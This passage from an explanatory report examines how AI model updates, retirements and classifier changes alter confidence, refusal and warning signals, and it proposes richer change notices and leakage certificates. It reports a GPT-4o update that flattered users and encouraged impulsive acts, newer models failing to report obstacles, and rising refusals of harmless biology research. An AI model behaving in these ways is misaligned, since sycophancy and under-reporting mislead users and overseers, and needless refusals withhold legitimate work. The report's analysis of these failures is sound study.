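The provider has more options if a safety classifier produces a score before it blocks a request. The provider could keep the share of harmless requests that the classifier blocks constant by resetting the threshold at every update, as Berlin does for security detectors. Shire and Kim's results suggest that this could work, but they measured a probe's flags, not a deployed product's refusals. A limit on the overall rate could also miss the kind of change that RefusalBench found. Suppose harmless protein research makes up 0.01% of all harmless requests. If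 refusals of that research rise from 33% to 77%, as they did on RefusalBench's benign prompts between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the overall rate rises by only 0.004 percentage points, which would go unnoticed with a target of 0.1%. The provider would need a separate limit for biology, and enough harmless biology requests to set it.

If a model's refusals come from its own training, there may be no single threshold to move. The developer could still train the new version to keep answering harmless requests that the old one answered, which is compatibility training with refusals counted as errors. Safe completions complicate this, because a partial answer is neither a refusal nor the full answer the user got before.

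Returning to the old version is in one respect easier for refusals than for wrong answers, because the customer can see a refusal and doesn't have to predict which requests went wrong. On the RefusalBench prompts, sending Opus 4.7's refusals to Opus 4.6 would have recovered answers to nearly all of the 23 prompts that the newer version had started to refuse, and the dual-use prompts would have stayed blocked. But it would also undo any tightening that Anthropic intended.

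When a new version instead answers a request that the old one would have refused, the customer sees an ordinary answer and no sign that anything changed. To find these cases, the customer would have to run the old version too, on every answered request or at least on a regular sample.

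## Release practices that limit the damage

A customer can compare two versions only while the provider still runs both. The results go out of date if the provider later changes a classifier or another part of the service. The usefulness of a comparison therefore depends on how providers release, change and retire their models.

### What pinning a version fixes

Pinning means requesting a fixed model snapshot instead of an alias. It prevents shifts caused by new weights for as long as the snapshot is available. Confidence and refusal signals also depend on the rest of the service, most of which can still change while the snapshot is pinned.

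| Part of the service | Does pinning fix it? |
|---|---|
| Weights | Yes at Anthropic. Google may send requests for an old name to a newer model |
| Safety classifiers | No |
| System prompt | Customers can keep their own prompt fixed in an API, but the provider controls the one in a chat app |
| Fallback model | Only if the customer names it |
| Sampling logic | No |

Anthropic advises customers who see unexpected behaviour from a stable model ID to suspect an update to the surrounding systems first. The GPT-5.6 section of OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes classifiers for cyber and biology misuse that the company is "continuously evolving". A refusal rate measured on a pinned model is therefore good evidence only for the period of the test.

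A classifier decides when the fallback model takes over, even when the customer has named that model. Anthropic doesn't publish the full routing behind its "default" setting.

Some models have no dated snapshot that developers can pin. In *Feature Request*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a researcher asked for one for the fast GPT-5 chat model so that published results would stay reproducible. Another developer had found that `gpt-5-chat-latest` suited their product better than GPT-5 but couldn't pin it.

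A change in a signal's meaning may not count as a breaking change. *Backward compatibility*, a copy of OpenAI's API documentation from August 2025, classifies behaviour changes between snapshots as backwards-compatible because model outputs vary by nature. Under that policy, a new snapshot could double the error rate among "90% sure" answers and still count as compatible. OpenAI advised pinning a version and running evaluations.

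Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, set a higher standard, which requires providers to let users specify the exact model version, keep old versions available for a reasonable period, and give users reason to trust that they will do both. They know of no provider of closed models that does all three. Anthropic meets part of the standard by keeping each version's weights unchanged, but it guarantees that most current models will stay available for only about a year.

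### Notice periods and retirement

Pinning a model snapshot delays a change in the weights until the provider retires that snapshot. These recent examples come from OpenAI, Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Google's changelog and Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces Google's later announcements.

| Model | Notice given | Old model ends | What happens to requests then |
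|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6 months | 11 December 2026 | They fail |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 months | 14 January 2027 | They fail |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60 days | 22 January 2027 | They fail |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29 days | 1 December 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash answers |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 14 days | 15 December 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon answers |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | None in the changelog | 8 October 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash answers |

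OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and three months for specialised variants, but may give only two weeks for previews. It allows shorter notice when safety or compliance requires it. GPT-4.1 got three months, less than the general promise, and OpenAI doesn't explain why in its list of retirements. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, and gave exactly 60 for Opus 4.5.

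In December 2025, Google's *Gemini deprecations* defined a shutdown as turning the model off completely. By October 2026, Google was instead sending requests for some retired models to newer ones. It began rerouting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash eight weeks after releasing that model. In September, it had assured existing users that the Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and would run "until further notice", but it announced the end of 2.5 Pro six weeks later. Retirement may work differently on Google Cloud's separate service, since Google Cloud warned customers in its May 2026 migration guide about errors when a model reaches its retirement date.

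An error interrupts a customer's software but shows that the model has been retired. Rerouting requests to another model keeps the software running, but the meaning of confidence scores and refusals may change. For example, a company that set a 90% confidence threshold on Gemini 2.5 Pro and missed the announcement would now be applying it to answers from Gemini 3.8 Flash. Rerouting may still suit a customer for whom an outage is worse than a poorly set threshold, so a provider could let each customer choose.

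A notice period is useful for testing only if outcomes arrive before it ends. A bank may not learn for weeks that a payment was fraudulent, so 14 days would be too short to compare two versions on new payments. The bank would have to use older payments with known outcomes. Notice for preview models can be even shorter. In *Gemini 3 Flash Preview support lifecycle*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Vu_Thanh_Tung asked about retirement and was promised at least two weeks' notice for previews. But in February 2026, Google announced the shutdown of Gemini 3 Pro Preview only 11 days ahead.

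Retiring a model can also undo a customer's own fixes. OpenAI retires fine-tuned models along with their base models, so a company that fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to improve its calibration will lose that version on 14 January 2027. Eight days earlier, OpenAI will stop letting existing customers start new self-serve fine-tuning jobs, so the company may not be able to fine-tune the replacement in the same way.

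### Migration guides and release notes

Migration guides are good for identifying changes that would break a program. In its guide to GPT-6, OpenAI tells developers to remove requests for token probabilities when the model reasons before answering. The guide also implies that GPT-6 Luna, the recommended replacement for GPT-4o, can still return them with reasoning turned off. A company that used GPT-4o's token probabilities to find errors must therefore choose between reasoning and token probabilities when it switches to Luna.

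Updates can also remove settings. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from its October 2026 API version. Even under earlier API versions, Claude 4.7 and later models reject any value except the default, so a customer who ran Opus 4.6 at a low temperature can't do the same with a newer Opus model.

Model providers usually describe changes in behaviour without giving rates. For example, OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask for clarification. A question from the model may therefore be weaker evidence that a task is seriously unclear, but developers can't tell how much weaker without testing.

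A prompt recommended in a guide can change what a model's warnings mean. To reduce needless pauses, OpenAI suggests a prompt that includes "Do not introduce unsolicited warnings, disclaimers, approval flows". The instruction covers only hypothetical risks, but the model has to judge which risks are hypothetical. If it also omits warnings about some real risks, users can rely less on the absence of a warning. A team that adopts this prompt should test it on tasks with known problems.

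Google describes the switch from Gemini 4 Argon to Carbon mainly in terms of format, cost and speed. According to Releasebot, existing integrations will keep working because both models use the same API schema. Google advises customers to check their time and output limits because Carbon may reason for longer. The notice doesn't cover confidence or refusals, although longer reasoning can change a score, as it did when GPT-5 rated business plans.

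Embedding models turn text into lists of numbers that search software compares. In November, Google said the new version of one such model uses the same "embedding space" as the preview it replaces, according to a notice reproduced by Releasebot. Old and new outputs are therefore comparable, so customers needn't recompute their stored numbers. Notices for chat models could include a similar statement about confidence scores.

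Most of this guidance leaves measurement to the customer. OpenAI recommends running representative requests on both models and comparing outputs, latency and cost. Comparing refusals, and accuracy at each confidence level, would also help, since a general review of the outputs can miss changes in either.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In a staged rollout, a provider gives a new version to a small share of users before everyone else. This limits how many people a bad update affects. It can also reveal problems, but only if the provider measures the right thing. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o passed a test on a small group of users, but OpenAI still had to withdraw it within days.

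The GPT-4o update finished rolling out in ChatGPT on 25 April and made the model noticeably sycophantic, according to OpenAI's account the following month. It flattered users, validated their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. Its approval of a plan had therefore become weaker evidence that the plan was good.

OpenAI's offline evaluations had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy. The update had also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thought had weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. User approval was a poor test for sycophancy because people often like being agreed with.

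OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to reduce the harm, and the next day began a rollback to the previous model version that took about 24 hours. ChatGPT users couldn't pin the earlier version, so they depended on OpenAI to restore it. A rollback restores the old signal, but the betting experiment by Dhuliawala and colleagues suggests that people's trust may take longer to recover.

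OpenAI promised to approve the model's behaviour explicitly before each launch and to let problems such as deception or unreliability block a release, even when the evidence was qualitative. It also planned tests for sycophancy and an optional early trial for users. It hadn't announced the April update beforehand because it expected the effect to be subtle. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future and to explain known limitations.

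Later releases partly fit this promise. OpenAI announced the change in GPT-5.2 Instant's tone, but only in words. It also disclosed that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol failed to report obstacles more often in two tests.

### Missing calibration results

The GPT-4 report of 2023 showed calibration before and after post-training. In November 2026, Hu and colleagues looked for calibration metrics in the reports for later major releases and found none. Their list has 26 entries from ten developers and includes GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 and Qwen3. Some reports measured factual accuracy, but none compared accuracy with the model's confidence.

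Like the smaller check by Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, the survey found no calibration results. Neither covers GPT-6, Claude 5 or Gemini 4, so they can't show what developers have reported for the newest models. Both also cover only the reports that accompany releases. OpenAI researchers published calibration results separately in 2024 with SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and Scale measures confidence on Humanity's Last Exam. Customers can use such results to compare some models, but new results don't come with each update.

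Hu and colleagues want developers to publish new calibration curves with each release, which would show how much post-training worsens calibration. Customers couldn't tell what had changed from the new version's curve alone, so providers would also need to publish the previous version's curve on the same questions.

On 11 November 2026 Google released Gemini Decision 1, which it says makes "calibrated" yes-or-no, category and rubric decisions. The announcement, as reproduced by Releasebot, contains no calibration figures. Even if the decisions are well calibrated on average, a customer with a fixed threshold would need to know how accurate they are near that threshold, and whether that accuracy will stay the same in Gemini Decision 2.

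### What a change notice could contain

A useful notice would give figures for both versions on the same inputs. The earlier findings suggest four parts:

| Part | Figures for each version | A change that an overall average could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | The share of answers at each confidence level, and how many were right | More answers pass a 90% threshold and more of them are wrong |
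| Refusals | Refusals and partial answers at each level of risk, by subject | The model refuses harmless biology requests more often |
| Warnings | How often the model warns when a problem exists and when it doesn't | The model stops reporting some obstacles |
| Conditions | Dates, prompts, reasoning settings, active classifiers and sample sizes | A classifier or setting causes the difference |

Such a notice could be a single line. If Anthropic had published one about the change in refusals of benign protein research, laboratories would have known to test their own requests before switching from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7. Instead, researchers outside Anthropic had to discover the change.

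Measurement should take little of a large provider's resources, since a few hundred high-confidence answers from each version can be enough to detect a doubled error rate. The provider could also run both versions without their classifiers to find the source of a change in refusals.

A notice can't replace the customer's own test, because the size of a shift can vary with the inputs, as it did when two versions of Claude Opus reviewed different sets of papers. A provider can use a single figure to warn users of a change, but that figure is a poor basis for adjusting a threshold.

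### Declaring an update's limits in advance

A provider could go further and state, before training, which inputs an update should affect. It would then have to show that behaviour on other inputs had barely changed. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, proposed a method for this in November 2026:

- Before training, the developer describes the region of inputs that the update may affect, such as medical questions.
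- The developer publishes a hash of the description. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and it lets people check later that the text hasn't changed.
- After training, both versions process the same traffic, and the developer counts how often their decisions differ outside the region. This rate is the leakage.
- The developer issues a certificate if the evidence shows that leakage is below a limit such as 5%.

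The hash prevents the developer from defining the region afterward to fit whatever changed. The region also has to be small, because if the update is allowed to affect everything, no change counts as leakage.

An overall limit on changed decisions wouldn't do the same job. If m is the share of traffic inside the region, the share of all decisions that change is

φ = m × (change rate inside) + (1 − m) × (leakage).

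In one update that taught the open model Qwen a new policy, the region the update was meant to change covered 8.9% of traffic, and 23.7% of the decisions in that region changed. These intended changes amount to 2.1% of all decisions, so the update would fail an overall limit of 1% even if no decisions changed outside the region.

The certificate needs no correct answers, because it only compares two versions. Suppose S of t decisions outside the region have changed so far. For each possible leakage rate p, Usama and Qadir compute

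M(p) = B(1 + S, 1 + t − S) / [p^S (1 − p)^(t − S)],

where B is the beta function, a standard function in probability. If p is the true rate, M(p) has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The method therefore rules out every rate for which M(p) has reached 20, and it issues a 5% certificate once it has ruled out every rate above 5%. The developer can check after every new input without raising the risk of a false certificate, much as in Li's method for monitoring a judge. If nothing has changed, 158 inputs outside the region are enough. If 2% of decisions have changed, it takes about 600.

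Ordinary updates did badly on this test. Usama and Qadir trained open models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters and tested them mainly on multiple-choice questions from eleven subject areas. When they trained a small set of added weights to teach a subject or a policy, only about 7% to 36% of the changed decisions fell inside the declared region. Although one medical update raised accuracy outside its region by just 1.1 percentage points, it switched 7.7% of decisions there between right and wrong and changed 9.9% in total.

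Anchoring worked much better. During training, the new version also learns to repeat the old version's decisions on unlabelled prompts in the format that customers use. This cut leakage by a factor of three to seven for updates that trained added weights. Anchored updates could receive a 5% certificate using a few hundred to a few thousand inputs, and the results held on data reserved for a final check. Large intended improvements survived, but one of the two main models lost part of a small gain in medical accuracy.

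The method doesn't yet work for open-ended chat. Processing requests in different batches changed the substance of 11% to 21% of an unchanged model's responses, and no update was certified. The method suits signals that end in a decision, such as whether to answer or refuse, or whether confidence passes a threshold. Customers of closed models could count changed decisions without access to the weights, but only the developer can declare the region before training.

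A limit of 5% may also be too loose for a rare but serious error. In the threshold example from the first section, the old version let 20 errors through in 1,000 questions. If an update changed 5% of those decisions, or 50, and each change let through another error, the total would rise to 70. An operator who uses high thresholds would need a tighter limit or a separate one for newly accepted answers. The certificate also doesn't show whether a change is good or bad, so accuracy tests are still necessary.

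### Change plans for medical AI

Regulators already let some developers agree on changes in advance. Usama and Qadir cite the EU AI Act, which exempts some changes from a new assessment if the original assessment covered them, and the US Food and Drug Administration's predetermined change control plans for medical devices.

Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance, a manufacturer submits a plan describing the changes it intends to make to an AI device, how it will develop and test them, their benefits and risks, and how it will release updates and inform users. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again each time, as long as it follows the plan and meets the agreed criteria. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

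Under these plans, the manufacturer sets the pass criteria before it sees the results, and an outside body reviews those criteria. Most language model releases lack both features. A device has a stated medical purpose, so the manufacturer knows which patients and outcomes to test. A general chatbot answers questions on almost any subject, so no single set of criteria could cover them all. Providers could more easily start with narrow products, such as a moderation score or a safety classifier.

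The value of a plan depends on its criteria. The hospital model that added laboratory results as an input would have passed a rule based on the share of all admitted patients it caught, even though it caught far fewer of those without laboratory results. A plan would have prevented this loss only if it had set a minimum for that group. A declared change region might also have revealed the loss if the developer had promised not to change decisions about these patients.

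### Measured and plausible benefits

The evidence is better for technical repairs than for release policies.

| Practice | Evidence of benefit |
|---|---|
| Resetting a score's threshold after an update | Shire and Kim brought false positives back to the target on average |
| Testing anchors before a switch | Zhang and Yang's audit chose a suitable remedy for two new model pairs but underestimated one shift |
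| Anchored training with a certificate | It limited changes on multiple-choice tasks in open models |
| Pinning | It holds the weights fixed, but its effect on signals depends on how much the classifiers change |
| Rollback | OpenAI restored GPT-4o's earlier version in about a day |
| Staged rollout | Plausible, but user ratings missed the GPT-4o problem |
| Longer notice and fuller migration guides | Plausible, because they give customers time and reasons to test |
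| Notices with rates for each signal | Plausible, because outside tests have found changes that such rates would reveal |

A provider could test the last two with fairly little effort. It could give some customers a detailed notice and others the usual one, then compare how many in each group test the new version, adjust a threshold or report an unexpected change. The number of customers who read the notice would, on its own, be weak evidence of whether it prevented errors.

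### Cost, urgent fixes and evasion

Providers have a good reason to retire old models. Anthropic does it to free capacity for new ones, and acknowledges that users then have to migrate and researchers lose access for comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models publicly available again eventually. Full service for every old version would be expensive, but customers need much less to test confidence and refusal signals. A provider could keep an old version available at low volume for a few months after moving ordinary traffic to the new one. OpenAI already sells some developers dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date, though this may be too expensive for a small customer.

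Keeping an old version available also keeps its faults. Few people would want OpenAI to have kept the sycophantic GPT-4o running for six months just to keep its behaviour stable. The case for a quick change is stronger when a model gives dangerous help. If a fault produces 10 harmful answers a day and a stricter classifier would stop them, waiting through a 60-day notice period would allow 600 more.

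When a classifier change is urgent, the provider can skip the wait but should still disclose it. The provider could tighten the classifier at once, publish the date and the policy area the same day, and report the effect on harmless requests once it has measured it. Customers could then treat refusals from before and after that date separately. OpenAI's exception for safety and compliance shortens the notice it gives before retiring a model. A similar rule for classifiers could allow immediate changes but require a prompt announcement. If the fix blocks too much legitimate work, the provider can loosen it and announce that too.

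A stronger objection is that detailed notices help attackers. If a developer announced that refusals had fallen on one kind of dangerous request, attackers would know where to try first. However, anyone with access to both versions can compare them by sending each the same prompts, as Weidener and colleagues did with three versions of Claude Opus. The figures that legitimate customers need most, such as how often the model refuses harmless requests, are also less useful for evasion than a list of prompts that get through. Anthropic's reversal over the hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5 suggests that concealment also causes problems.

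A reasonable compromise is to publish refusal rates for harmless requests by subject, give only broad figures for dangerous ones, and keep the test prompts private. Outside evaluators could check the full results. The hash in Usama and Qadir's method could help, because a developer can publish it without revealing the hashed text. For a sensitive safeguard, the developer could show the declared region only to an auditor, who could confirm that the developer chose it before training and that the update stayed within it.
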